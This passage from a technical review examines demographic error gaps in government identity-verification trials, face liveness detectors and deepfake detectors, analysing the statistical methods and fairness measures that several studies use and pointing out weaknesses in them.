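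None of the pass marks limits the gap between groups. For liveness, they cover false alarms, misses, speed and, for active systems, user satisfaction. If two age groups were the same size, a system that wrongly flagged 2% of younger users and 7.6% of older ones would average 4.8% and pass under the 5% limit. DHS already knows its volunteers' ages, so it could prevent this with little extra work by applying the limit to each age group separately.

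*DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reported that DHS extended the programme to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents in September 2026. The attacks in the 2025 liveness test were physical, ranging from printouts to masks and more expensive specialised methods. The genuine recordings would be the most useful part of a deepfake test for studying unequal errors. If DHS runs deepfake detectors on genuine footage of its volunteers, it can report how often the detectors wrongly flag people of each age, sex, race and skin tone.

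### Five identity checks on people's own phones

Conditions in GSA's study were less controlled than in a laboratory but closer to those a real applicant would face. Fatima and colleagues analysed results from 3,991 people whom the agency recruited between August 2023 and April 2024 through local outreach, social media and survey panels. GSA aimed for good numbers in five racial and ethnic groups. It also sought people from across the states and territories so that the test would include most kinds of state-issued identity card.

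GSA removed most of the vendors' branding and did not tell participants whether they had passed. A real applicant who fails can often wipe the lens, move to a window and try again. The participants had no reason to do this, so the study measures how often the first try fails and probably overstates how many people would end up without access.

The researchers also mixed in known fraudulent attempts so that a vendor could not do well by accepting everyone, but they left these attempts out of the published results. A low refusal rate in the study could therefore come from good software or from a lenient threshold.

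The paper identifies the vendors only by animal names, so another agency choosing among them cannot tell which refused more than half of all honest users. A 2023 GSA privacy document listed TransUnion, Socure, Jumio, LexisNexis, Incode and red violet as candidates, and one of the six seems to have dropped out, according to Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective*.

### How the study decided what counts as a gap

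Statisticians call the resampling method behind Fatima and colleagues' margins the bootstrap. For each product it works as follows.

1. Calculate the overall wrongful refusal rate, $\hat\pi$, and the rate $\hat\pi_k$ in each of the thirteen categories of race, sex, age and skin tone.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the participants, putting each person back after drawing them. Some people appear several times and others never. Everyone keeps their own categories and results.
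3. Recalculate the rate in each category. Call it $\hat\pi_k^{b}$.
4. Record the largest shift in any category, $\phi=\max_k|\hat\pi_k^{b}-\hat\pi_k|$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 1,000 values of $\phi$.
6. Set the margin $M$ at the 97.5th percentile of these values, so that only about 25 of the 1,000 samples had a larger shift.
7. Call the product inequitable if the rate in any category lies outside $\hat\pi\pm M$.

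The redrawing in step 2 simulates GSA recruiting different people. It draws whole people to preserve the overlap between categories. For example, a 60-year-old Black woman who fails a check raises the failure rate for Black people, women, people over 50 and her skin-tone band.

The margins are slightly wider than their 95% label implies. Because $\phi$ ignores the direction of the shift, the 95th percentile would have given 95% bounds. With the 97.5th percentile, the risk of finding a gap where none exists falls to about 2.5%, but real gaps are a little harder to detect.

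| Product | Wrongful refusal rate | Range that counts as equitable | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (lower) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black; Monk shades 7 to 10 (both higher) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

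(The paper prints Hedgehog's upper limit as 63.1%, apparently with two digits swapped.)

Dingo refused more than 21.3% of Black participants and of those with the darkest skin tones, at least a third above its average. Many participants presumably belong to both groups, so these two findings are not independent. Wombat refused fewer than 9.7% of Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, and refused everyone else at least one and a half times as often. The method requires strong evidence before declaring a gap, so the gaps for both systems are unlikely to be due to chance.

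### What "equitable" means here

A verdict of "equitable" from this test is much weaker evidence. Marmot had the best results of the five, and Fatima and colleagues describe its performance as consistently fair. But it could have refused 6% of one group and 15% of another, two and a half times the rate, and still been described that way. If the 25% limit in the federal guidelines for face matching applied to refusals, the highest rate allowed for Marmot would be about 13%, so a group's refusal rate could exceed the limit and still fall within Marmot's range of 6% to 15%.

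The smallest groups largely determine $M$, which makes the range far too generous for the largest ones. Suppose that half of Dingo's users were men and half were women, and that it refused 10.8% of the men and 20.8% of the women. With about 2,000 people of each sex, there would be practically no chance that luck had caused such a gap. Both rates lie inside Dingo's range, so the test would call the product equitable by sex. (This is an invented case, and the paper reports no such gap.)

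A product can pass more easily when fewer people test it, because its margin is wider. Badger and Wombat had nearly the same refusal rate, but Badger's margin was 7.9 points and Wombat's was 4.9, likely because the researchers removed different numbers of participants from each product's results. Margins shrink roughly with the square root of the number of people, so the groups that set Badger's margin probably had only about two fifths as many people as Wombat's. With Wombat's margin, Badger's range would have ended at about 19%. Fatima and colleagues reported a rate close to 22% for Monk shades 7 to 10, which is outside that range, so Badger may have passed only because fewer people tested it.

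Hedgehog refused more than half of its honest users, but it also stayed within its range in every category, so a buyer who looked only at equity would have no reason to reject it. Fatima and colleagues describe its overall performance as poor and do not count it among the equitable products, although it meets their definition of equitable. It had the widest margin of the five, partly because chance variation is greatest when a rate is near 50%. It would also satisfy a 25% limit like the one for face matching, since a group at the top of its range would do only about 15% worse than average.

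The results for dark skin are more worrying when all five products are considered together. Dingo had a clear gap, and Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger each had a rate for Monk shades 7 to 10 close to the upper limit. Fatima and colleagues mention this in their discussion of sample sizes and note that the three results were not significant. But the margin is meant to guard against chance gaps when thirteen categories are tested, and skin tone was an obvious concern before the study began. A test planned for this group alone might well have found a significant gap in most of the products. The four results are not independent, however, because the same people used every product, presumably often in the same room and with the same phone and card.

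### Why people failed and who gave up

The study combines refusals from every step, so Dingo's gap could come from a liveness check that makes errors on dark faces or from a face matcher that performs poorly on the small portrait on a driving licence.

Document checks alone could account for a large share of the failures. In the first part of DHS's 2024 demonstration, 12 products judged 1,000 genuine cards and 1,000 fakes. Their accuracy depended on which state issued the card and which phone photographed it, Biometric Update reported. DHS recommended choosing products with error rates below 10%, and the federal guidelines took their limit from that recommendation. A document check with an error rate near that limit would explain nearly all of Marmot's 10.5%. It could also create gaps between groups who live in different states, before any software examined a face.

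The absence of people who gave up partway matters most for the age results. None of the five products fell outside its range for any age group (18 to 30, 31 to 50, or 51 and over), which seems to conflict with DHS's finding for active checks. The older people who struggled most may have been among those missing. The results could also differ because the GSA products relied on ordinary selfies and may not have asked users to perform any movements. The wide margins could also have hidden a gap. If two age groups of equal size had rates of 9% and 20%, each would be 5.5 points from the average, which is within the margins of both Badger and Hedgehog. The GSA study is therefore weak evidence that age makes no difference.

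Fatima and colleagues defend a 10% refusal rate as reasonable because the alternatives are office visits, which are less convenient, and checks based only on a name, birth date and social security number, which are easier to cheat. They also expect fewer errors where a product can compare a card with the issuing agency's records. However, the convenience of an online check does not help applicants who fail it and cannot travel to an office.

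GSA promised a fuller report analyzing every step, and a spokesperson said to expect it in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024). In its answers to questions about the study, GSA said the report would explore the causes of failed and inconclusive checks. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have published it. GSA also collected participants' income and education and the camera resolution of their phones, so it could check whether Dingo's gap remains between Black and white participants with similar phones.

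## Laboratory studies of why face liveness errors differ between groups

NIST and the agencies behind the live trials had no control over how developers trained their software, so they could measure gaps between groups but not explain them. University researchers can look for causes by training their own models and changing one thing at a time. The main suspected causes are the smaller amount of light that dark skin reflects, reliance on fine skin texture, unbalanced training data, the choice of threshold, and traits such as glasses or make-up.

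In *Demographic Bias in Presentation Attack Detection of Iris Recognition Systems* (2020), Fang, Damer and colleagues describe their iris study as the first analysis of demographic gaps in any kind of liveness check. Later face studies used stored images and passive checks, so they cannot explain the age gap in active checks.

### Sex, make-up, beards and glasses

Public collections of attack images rarely include information about the people in them. So for *Fairness in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2022) merged six collections and asked five people to label each face by sex and six other traits. The merged set has 947 people in 8,190 videos and 4,600 photos, but it is less varied than those totals suggest. One collection of web photos, which pairs real faces with wax figures, accounts for 745 of the people. The videos show only the other 202 people but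 supply about 97% of the images.

The researchers trained four models. One uses local binary patterns, which describe fine texture by comparing each pixel with its neighbours, and the other three are neural networks. The table shows equal error rates, which are the error rates at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. Each sex has its own threshold.

| Model | Trained on both sexes: men / women | Trained on men: men / women | Trained on women: men / women |
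|---|---|---|---|
| Local binary patterns | 11.1% / 17.7% | 12.6% / 16.2% | 19.0% / 18.7% |
| ResNet50 | 2.5% / 3.0% | 3.0% / 5.9% | 13.1% / 10.6% |
| DeepPixBis | 1.2% / 1.6% | 1.3% / 3.5% | 11.0% / 7.5% |
| LMFD-PAD | 1.9% / 2.6% | 2.2% / 3.9% | 9.9% / 9.2% |

Every model trained on one sex made more errors on the other, which is good evidence that leaving a group out of training puts it at a disadvantage. But models trained only on women made more errors on women than models trained only on men did. Fang and colleagues suggest that models learn better features from men. A simpler explanation is that the training data has 2.1 images of men for every image of a woman, so the women-only models had far fewer images to learn from. Retraining the men-only models on the same number of images as the women-only models would show which explanation is right.

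Some of the gap that remains after training on both sexes may come from make-up. LMFD-PAD had an error rate of 4.2% on faces with make-up and 2.0% on the rest. The rates for DeepPixBis were 2.5% and 1.2%, while ResNet50 showed no difference. Few of the men wear make-up, and the researchers compared all made-up faces with all others, so they could not separate the effect of make-up from that of sex. Glasses clearly raised the error rate in two of the four models. Three of the four made fewer errors on bearded faces, although the paper's abstract lists beards among the features that leave people less protected. Fang and colleagues did not label head coverings, race or skin tone, so their data cannot show whether a headscarf or turban causes false alarms.

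The experiments isolated the effect of training on faces partly hidden by glasses, a beard or a fringe. When ResNet50 was trained only on uncovered faces, its error rate was 11.4% on partly hidden faces and 4.9% on uncovered ones. Training on both kinds lowered the rates to 2.9% and 2.0%. A developer could probably remove much of this gap by adding pictures of partly hidden faces to the training data.

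Equal error rates may understate the gaps a bank's customers would face, because a bank would choose a stricter threshold. Kleidermacher and colleagues read the paper's results as showing that, with misses held at 0.5% to 1%, false alarm rates could differ by up to 6 percentage points between men and women and by up to 30 points between people with and without a fringe.

### Accuracy Balanced Fairness and FairSWAP

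To compare models, Fang and colleagues proposed a score called Accuracy Balanced Fairness (ABF). For a threshold $T$, it takes the largest difference between any two groups' miss rates (APCER) and the largest difference between their false alarm rates (BPCER). It divides each difference by one minus the worst group's rate:

$$A(T)=\frac{\max_{i,j}|\text{APCER}_i(T)-\text{APCER}_j(T)|}{1-\max_i\text{APCER}_i(T)},\qquad B(T)=\frac{\max_{i,j}|\text{BPCER}_i(T)-\text{BPCER}_j(T)|}{1-\max_i\text{BPCER}_i(T)}$$

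$$\text{ABF}(T)=1-\big(\alpha A(T)+(1-\alpha)B(T)\big)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much misses count, and the researchers set it to 0.5. The best score is 1. An older measure for face matching, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, has the same form without the denominators. Fang and colleagues added them so that a poor detector with equal error rates across groups would not outscore an excellent one with a small gap between groups.

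The denominators only partly achieve this. If a detector wrongly flags half of the honest users in every group and misses half of the attacks, both differences are zero and the detector scores a perfect 1. Kleidermacher and colleagues are therefore wrong to read a score of 0.8 as 80% accurate and 80% fair. ABF also hides large ratios between groups' error rates when errors are rare. In the invented example from the first section, raising the threshold from 1.88 to 2.38 increases ABF from 0.97 to 0.99, even though group B's risk of a false alarm grows from 2.8 to 3.5 times group A's.

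Fang and colleagues suspected that their models were learning features of the person as well as signs of an attack. To counter this, their method, FairSWAP, pastes a patch from one training picture into the same position in another, so a man's face may contain part of a woman's. Genuine faces receive patches only from other genuine faces, and any picture containing part of an attack counts as an attack.

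With both sexes in the training data, FairSWAP reduced women's error rates in all four models and men's in three. The gap between the sexes shrank from 0.40 to 0.26 points for DeepPixBis and from 0.68 to 0.53 for LMFD-PAD, but stayed at just under half a point for ResNet50. The main benefit for the neural networks was therefore fewer errors for both sexes, which may only reflect more varied training pictures. Swapping patches only within each group would test whether mixing the groups matters.

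### Average scores, spread and threshold

An error rate shows how many people fall on the wrong side of a threshold but not how the scores are distributed. Abduh and Ivrissimtzis (2022), in *Race Bias Analysis of Bona Fide Errors in Face Anti-Spoofing*, examined the scores. They trained a network to compress and rebuild pictures of genuine faces, and used the difference between each picture and its rebuilt version as the score. The network should rebuild unfamiliar material, such as a printed face, less accurately.

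One version was trained on data from 50 people, one of them Black. Another was trained on the Spoof in the Wild (SiW) collection, which has 165 people, about 12 of them Black. The researchers tested both versions on 200 genuine SiW images from each of four groups (Black, Asian, white and Indian people). They assigned the race labels themselves.

In the SiW-trained version, Asian faces had a higher average score than Indian faces (0.0446 against 0.0355) and a similar spread. This resembles the invented example, where one group's curve is further along than the other's. Black and Asian faces had closer averages (0.0418 and 0.0446), but Black faces' scores were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.0142 against 0.0109. The next table shows roughly what these figures would mean if the scores followed bell curves, though the real scores did not quite do so.

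| Threshold | Black people wrongly flagged | Asian people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 41% | 49% |
| 0.054 | 19.5% | 19.4% |
| 0.070 | 2.4% | 1.0% |

The group with more false alarms changes as the threshold rises. In the real data, too, a few Black faces had very high scores, so Black people fared worst at some high thresholds. Abduh and Ivrissimtzis found that significant gaps often disappeared and then reappeared as the threshold rose, so a developer looking for the fairest threshold may find several. The threshold can change the size and direction of a gap, but it cannot create one unless the software scores the groups differently.

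The study doesn't establish why the spreads differ. The 200 images of Black people come from at most a dozen individuals, and the significance tests treat each image as independent. One person filmed in an unusual room could noticeably widen the spread. The researchers also ran the SiW-trained version on 200 photos per group from Racial Faces in the Wild, a general collection with race labels. Black faces had the lowest average score and the narrowest spread in that test, so the earlier pattern probably reflects the particular people or recordings in SiW.

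### Who is in the training data

In the study by Abduh and Ivrissimtzis, Black people had the lowest combined error (the average of the false alarm and miss rates) of the four groups. Their error was 13.5% with the first version of the network and 11.5% with the second, compared with 26% and 21% for white people, who made up a much larger share of both training sets. Researchers often blame gaps on training data with too few people from some groups, but if a group's share of the data were the main factor, Black people should have had the highest error in this study.

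A second program could often use the network's compressed version of a face to tell two groups apart, although the network had never received race labels. The compressed version therefore contained information about race, but this doesn't show that the information affected the scores.

For *CASIA-SURF CeFA* (2020), Liu, Tan and colleagues filmed 500 people from each of three groups, which allowed a larger test. Each person supplied one genuine recording, two of printed photos and one of a replayed video. They first tested two existing detectors, whose training data they describe as mostly East Asian. The table shows combined error rates.

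| Detector | African | Central Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-SEF (colour, depth and infrared) | 13.9% | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| FAS-BAS (colour only) | 14.2% | 26.1% | 15.4% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to the training data. That fits the first detector, but the second did slightly better on Africans than on East Asians. A shortage of both Africans and Central Asians in the training data also does not explain why errors were so much more common for Central Asians. Dark skin does not explain this either, since it should have affected Africans most. Differences in rooms or lighting between the groups' recording sessions could produce the same pattern.

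The researchers then trained a new model on all three kinds of image from 200 people in one group and tested it on 400 people from the other two. Its combined error was 0.6% after training on Africans, 1.5% after training on East Asians and 4.4% after training on Central Asians. The training groups were the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain these differences, although it might explain those in the single-sex experiment. But Liu and colleagues did not report the error for the group the model had trained on, so the results don't show how much a group's error rises when it is left out of training. The evidence that leaving a group out does harm is stronger than the evidence that including only a small share of it does.

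### Light reflected by dark skin and skin texture

Dark skin reflects less light, so a camera may capture less of the detail that liveness software relies on. Ndibwile, Landon and Tuyisenge (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Local Binary Patterns*, put the reduction at 30% to 50% and tried to correct for it. They used a simple texture model with Liu and colleagues' recordings, and its accuracy was at first 3.41 percentage points higher for East Asians than for Africans (3.07 in the paper's abstract). Stronger contrast and brightness correction for pictures of Africans cut the gap to 1.89 points, and separate thresholds for each group cut it to 0.75.

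This experiment comes closest to testing the effect of light, but it does not isolate that effect. The software applied the stronger correction based on the person's ethnic label, even if the picture was already bright. The researchers chose the settings partly to maximise accuracy for Africans, and they did not report results with the strong correction applied to everyone's pictures. Three quarters of the images show attacks, so the change in accuracy may have come mostly from catching more attacks, with little benefit to honest users.

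The final test included only 50 Africans. Ndibwile and colleagues conclude that no significant gap remained, but they used McNemar's test, which compares two methods on the same samples. It is unsuitable for comparing two ethnic groups, which have no samples in common.

To avoid sorting users by ethnicity, Ndibwile and colleagues suggest applying all three thresholds to everyone and combining the results by weighted voting or averaging. With fixed weights, however, that amounts to using a single threshold for everyone, so the method would lose the advantage of separate thresholds. For example, if two of three equal votes are enough, the middle threshold decides every case.

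Liu and colleagues' depth and infrared recordings offer another way to examine the effect of light. When they trained a detector on one group and tested it on the others, the average combined error was 12.6% with colour alone, 6.1% with depth alone, 6.4% with infrared alone and 2.2% with all three. They suggest that infrared helps because skin colours differ less in it. But depth helped about as much, and a depth sensor can detect that a printed photo is flat whatever the person's skin colour. These figures are also averages, which could fall even if the gap between groups stayed the same.

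NIST saw no obvious trend by race, which suggests that reflected light matters little in good photographs. It could plausibly matter more in dim rooms or on cheap cameras.

The evidence is contradictory on whether a reliance on texture causes error rates to differ between groups, so this explanation remains a conjecture. Fang and colleagues found a gap of 6.6 points between men and women with the texture model, and gaps of less than one point with the neural networks. But Ndibwile and colleagues found a larger gap between Africans and East Asians with a neural network, ResNet18 (4.08 points), than with their uncorrected texture model, even though ResNet18 was more accurate overall.

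### Transformers and convolutional networks

A convolutional network, such as ResNet18, analyses small neighbouring areas of a picture and gradually combines them. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and compares all of them with each other from the start. Some research suggests that transformers rely less on texture, which might make them fairer if texture is to blame. Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026), in *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, tested this idea in June with ResNet18 and a transformer called DeiT-S. Both had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of general photos. The researchers trained them further on Africans and East Asians from Liu and colleagues' collection and kept the Central Asians for the test. They reported these false alarm rates:

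| Model | African | East Asian | Central Asian (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.38% | 0.18% | 10.44% |
| DeiT-S | 0.73% | 0.47% | 2.89% |

The transformer was no fairer than ResNet18 to the two groups in the training data, Africans and East Asians. Its combined error differed by 0.13 points between them, compared with 0.10 for ResNet18. The paper reports an 83% reduction in the gap, but this compares the 0.13 with the 0.75 from the earlier texture model. The 0.75 was a difference in accuracy, not combined error, and the comparison leaves out ResNet18, the convolutional network that the study was meant to test.

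The image counts cast serious doubt on the more impressive-looking result for Central Asians. Ntung and colleagues count 1,793 images in that test as attacks and about 30,000 as genuine. But according to Ndibwile and colleagues, the collection has only 30,000 images of Central Asians in total, and three quarters of them show printed photos or replayed videos. Ntung and colleagues therefore appear to have counted the photos and videos as living people and only the silicone masks as attacks.

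The totals for the other groups fit the same explanation. The African and East Asian tests each have 15,392 images, which equals 6,000 (a fifth of a group's 30,000) plus 9,392 others, presumably of masks. The 3D mask test has 21,392, which equals two sets of 6,000 plus the same 9,392. If so, a model that correctly flagged a printed photo would have been counted as raising a false alarm. The 10.44% and 2.89% would then be poor measures of how often honest users are refused, and the study would not show that transformers are fairer.

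Results can also vary by chance from one training run to the next. Ntung and colleagues also trained a small transformer from scratch. Its overall accuracy was 96.5%, but they note that restarting the training could lower this to 92%. A change that large could easily hide or create a gap of a few points between groups. To attribute a gap to the type of network, researchers would need to train each model many times and report the range of results.

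Even a sound comparison of this kind might not apply to commercial products, which may have been trained on data from many more people and use designs that their makers keep secret. Vendors are better placed to test the causes in their own software. Abduh and Ivrissimtzis mention a 2022 white paper by the vendor ID R&D on a large test by Bixelab, an accredited laboratory, where the goal was to keep the false alarm rate below a set limit for every group. Such a test can reveal a gap between groups, but to find the cause, the vendor would have to retrain the software with one thing changed, such as one group's share of the training data, and repeat the test.

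## Error gaps in detectors of fake images and video

Since 2021, researchers have measured gaps between groups in how often deepfake detectors mistake real faces for fakes, mostly using research detectors and public face datasets. In most tests, the detectors made this mistake more often with women than with men. Results by race and skin tone vary, and two teams that ran the same detectors on the largest dataset disagree about whether light or dark faces get the worst results.

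### The first comparison by race and sex

Trinh and Liu (2021), in *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection*, tested three detectors. MesoInception4 is a small neural network, Xception is a larger one, and Face X-Ray looks for the border where one face was pasted onto another. All three were trained on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of 1,000 real and 4,000 altered videos. Trinh and Liu also trained some versions on blended images, which a program generates in large numbers by pasting part of one face onto another.

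They tested the detectors on real photos from two collections with race labels, and on new blended images of each group. These are the false alarm rates:

| Group | MesoInception4 | Xception | MesoInception4, blended training | Xception, blended training | Face X-Ray, blended training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 30.7% | 27.6% | 8.7% | 6.8% | 12.1% |
| White women | 39.4% | 27.2% | 19.0% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
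| African men | 33.5% | 38.2% | 11.6% | 9.4% | 12.7% |
| African women | 41.6% | 40.3% | 15.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% |
| Asian men | 33.3% | 30.4% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 15.1% |
| Asian women | 40.9% | 28.7% | 26.4% | 22.4% | 18.9% |
| Indian men | 36.9% | 32.1% | 12.3% | 7.4% | 16.3% |
| Indian women | 49.4% | 31.0% | 20.0% | 13.5% | 16.3% |

All three versions with blended training flagged Asian women most often, at 1.6 to 3.3 times the rate for white men. The extra training improved Xception for everyone, but white men benefited much more than Asian women. The two groups had started with almost equal false alarm rates, which then fell by three quarters for white men and about a fifth for Asian women.

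The paper's headline gap of 10.7 percentage points combines false alarms and misses. It comes from Xception without blended training, which misclassified 31.3% of the images of white women and 20.6% of those of African women. Yet African women had that version's highest false alarm rate. The published rates imply that about 92% of the test images of African women were fakes, compared with 72% for white women, so false alarms hardly affected the overall error rate for African women. If half of each group's images had been fakes, both groups would have had an error rate of about 30%.

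### Contest winners and relabelled collections

*Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) examined the five winning entries in the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a public contest. Almost half of the contest's hidden test videos came from a collection featuring 3,011 paid actors, who had stated their own age and gender. Eight raters had judged each actor's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types from pale to very dark. The researchers therefore had age, gender and skin-type labels for 4,945 test videos.

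Each winning detector wrongly flagged between 141 and 307 real videos as fake. Hazirbas and colleagues call these errors false negatives. People with the two darkest skin types made up about a third of the actors but 42% to 50% of the false alarms. The paper gives each group's share of the errors, not its error rate. If the real videos had the same mix of skin types as the whole collection, people with those skin types were about one and a half to two times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. Women accounted for 54% to 60% of the false alarms, although the collection had similar numbers of men and women.

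Most other collections had no such labels. Xu, Terhörst and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Fairness in Deepfake Detection with Massively Annotated Databases*, added labels for sex, age, skin colour and other traits to five standard collections and tested three detectors. According to Joshi (2025), in *Age-Diverse Deepfake Dataset*, they found that representation in the data was uneven and that the detectors' performance was biased.

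Some of the labels were unreliable. In *AI-Face*, Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024) asked three people to judge a random sample of the images. The labels for sex matched the majority's judgment for 90% of the images from one collection but only 71% from another. Wrong labels tend to make gaps look smaller because they mix the groups. If the groups were the same size and a random 29% of each were mislabeled, a true gap of 10 percentage points would look like about 4.

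### A benchmark of more than a million images

Lin and colleagues checked those labels while building AI-Face, a benchmark that more recent fairness papers have used. It contains 400,885 real faces and 1,245,660 fakes made with 37 methods, from face swaps in videos to image generators such as Midjourney.

Software supplied nearly all the labels. For skin tone, it found the main colour among the skin pixels and chose the closest shade on the Monk scale. The result depends on the lighting, so the same person could be labelled medium in a bright room and dark in a dim one. For sex and age, the researchers trained a classifier on photos from IMDb and Wikipedia profiles.

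The researchers trained 12 detectors on four fifths of the images and tested them on the rest. For each detector, they measured the gap between the best and worst groups in false alarms and in misses, and reported the larger gap.

| Groups compared | Detector with the smallest gap | Detector with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Light, medium and dark skin | 2.6 points | 19.9 points |
| Women and men | 3.2 points | 6.3 points |
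| Five age groups | 5.4 points | 47.5 points |
| Sex and skin tone combined | 6.1 points | 21.4 points |

The error gaps between women and men almost certainly come from false alarms, because the detectors missed too few fakes to account for them. Lin and colleagues report that the detectors consistently flagged real women as fake more often than real men.

They also report that lighter faces were flagged more often, and suggest that this is because the three lightest Monk shades make up only 0.97% of the collection. In *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026) ran ten of the same trained detectors on the same test images, but reported the highest false alarm rates for dark-skinned women and men, up to 33.0% with EfficientNet-B4. The gap between that detector's highest and lowest groups was 24.1 percentage points.

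That figure conflicts with their own table, where the larger of EfficientNet-B4's two gaps across the same six groups is 17.6 points, so the gap in false alarms cannot exceed that. Either one of the figures is wrong or the two come from different images or groupings. To settle this, one of the teams would need to publish the number of real images and false alarms in each group. Until then, AI-Face is poor evidence about which skin tones fare worst.

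### How high accuracy can hide a large gap

On AI-Face, Xception classified 96.3% of the images correctly but wrongly flagged 13.0% of the real ones. Its accuracy was high mostly because three quarters of the images are fakes, and it missed fewer than 1% of those. Small groups affect overall accuracy even less, since misclassifying every face with one of the three lightest skin shades would lower it by only about one percentage point.

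Researchers often prefer to report AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real image. Ten of the 12 detectors had an AUC above 98%. But AUC measures only how well the scores separate fakes from real images across all thresholds, while a detector in use flags people at one threshold.

In Trinh and Liu's tests, Xception without blended training had nearly the same AUC for African faces (80.3%) as for white faces (79.3%). But at the chosen threshold, it wrongly flagged 38.4% of real African faces and 27.4% of real white faces. It also caught 78% of fake African faces and 69% of fake white faces. African faces apparently got higher scores whether real or fake, so the shared threshold produced more false alarms for them and more misses for white faces.

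### FairTalking-Bench and its four measures

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced FairTalking-Bench, a benchmark of talking-head videos. It has 2,964 real videos and 23,712 fakes from eight generators, which make each fake from one photo and a voice recording. The videos are balanced across four racial groups, two sexes and six age bands. Eight trained people corrected labels produced by software, and an expert checked samples of their work.

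The researchers first tested 17 existing detectors without retraining them, and 15 had an AUC below 72%. One of them, TALL, had an AUC of 35.8%, which is worse than guessing, but still classified 88.5% of the videos correctly. About 89% of the test videos are fakes, so a program that called everything fake would have been slightly more accurate than TALL.

Wu and colleagues then trained four detectors on the new videos and measured the gaps between groups in four ways. In the formulas, $g$ is a group, $y$ is the true label, $\hat y$ is the detector's label, and $k$ is either real or fake. FPR is the false alarm rate and ACC is the share of videos classified correctly.

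$$F_{\text{FPR}}=\sum_g\left|\text{FPR}_g-\text{FPR}_{\text{overall}}\right|$$

$$F_{\text{OAE}}=\max_g\text{ACC}_g-\min_g\text{ACC}_g$$

$$F_{\text{DP}}=\max_k\left[\max_g P(\hat y=k\mid g)-\min_g P(\hat y=k\mid g)\right]$$

$$F_{\text{MEO}}=\max_k\left[\max_g P(\hat y=k\mid y=k,g)-\min_g P(\hat y=k\mid y=k,g)\right]$$

The first adds up how far each group's false alarm rate is from the overall rate. The second is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. The third is the gap in how often the detector calls a group's videos fake, rightly or wrongly. The fourth, also used in the AI-Face table above, is the larger of the gap in false alarms and the gap in misses.

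Here is an invented test with 100 real and 100 fake videos for each of three groups:

| Group | Real videos flagged | Fakes caught | Accuracy | All videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 95 | 96.5% | 48.5% |
| B | 6 | 97 | 95.5% | 51.5% |
| C | 13 | 96 | 91.5% | 54.5% |

The overall false alarm rate is 21 out of 300, or 7%. $F_{\text{FPR}}$ is therefore $|2-7|+|6-7|+|13-7|=12$ points. $F_{\text{OAE}}$ is 5 points and $F_{\text{DP}}$ is 6. The gap in false alarms is 11 points and the gap in misses is 2, so $F_{\text{MEO}}$ is 11.

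$F_{\text{FPR}}$ grows with the number of groups. Splitting each group in the example into two identical halves would double it to 24 without changing the detector's results for anyone. In the benchmark, Xception has an $F_{\text{FPR}}$ of 41 with eight groups and 350 with 48.

$F_{\text{DP}}$ has a different problem, because even a perfect detector would have a gap if some groups had a larger share of fakes in the test. Xception, TALL and a detector called Adapter all score 5.63 on it, although Xception's $F_{\text{MEO}}$ is four times Adapter's. *Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection* (2023) uses the largest difference in false alarm rates, which is easier to interpret for someone worried about wrongful flags.

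These are the results for the four detectors when their training data was balanced, with people grouped by race and sex:

| Detector | AUC | $F_{\text{MEO}}$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 99.98% | 22.2 points | 10.3 to 36.0 |
| FTCN | 99.54% | 31.0 points | 21.1 to 68.7 |
| TALL | 99.92% | 11.1 points | 5.0 to 23.5 |
| Adapter | 99.99% | 5.6 points | 2.7 to 14.7 |

The test has only 291 real videos, about 36 for each of the eight groups, so Adapter's gap probably amounts to two videos. TALL's accuracy implies about 13 errors in the whole test. Even if its underlying false-alarm rate were the same for every group, 13 false alarms would typically leave about nine percentage points between the highest and lowest groups' observed rates, so TALL's gap could easily be due to chance. Xception's gap of about eight videos is much less likely to be due to chance.

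Wu and colleagues report that accuracy was lowest for Black people with nearly all eight generators and highest for white people. But at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the detector FTCN caught 91.5% of the fakes of Black people and 86.8% of those of white people. If the accuracy figures include real videos, more false alarms for Black people might explain this apparent contradiction, but Wu and colleagues do not give false alarm rates for named groups.

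A deeper problem is that the benchmark's real and fake videos show different people, and the detectors seem to have relied on that difference. When tested on new fakes of the same people who appear in the real videos, Xception's AUC fell from 99.95% to 46%, about as good as guessing. The other three detectors fell to between 42% and 55%. The gaps in the table may therefore be a poor guide to how a detector that has learned to recognise signs of fakery would perform.

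### A dataset balanced by age

The widest error gaps on AI-Face were between age groups, and older collections are of little use for studying these gaps. Joshi used software to estimate ages in FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, another standard collection. Of 1,575 real videos, only five showed someone aged 51 or over, and none showed anyone under 19.

Joshi built a dataset with 525 real items and about 700 to 760 fakes in each of five age groups. Many of the real faces came from a photo collection that already had age labels. Each of the three detectors trained on this dataset had an equal error rate of 1.4% to 3.9% for people aged 19 to 35, but under 1% for people aged 10 to 18 and for those aged 51 or over.

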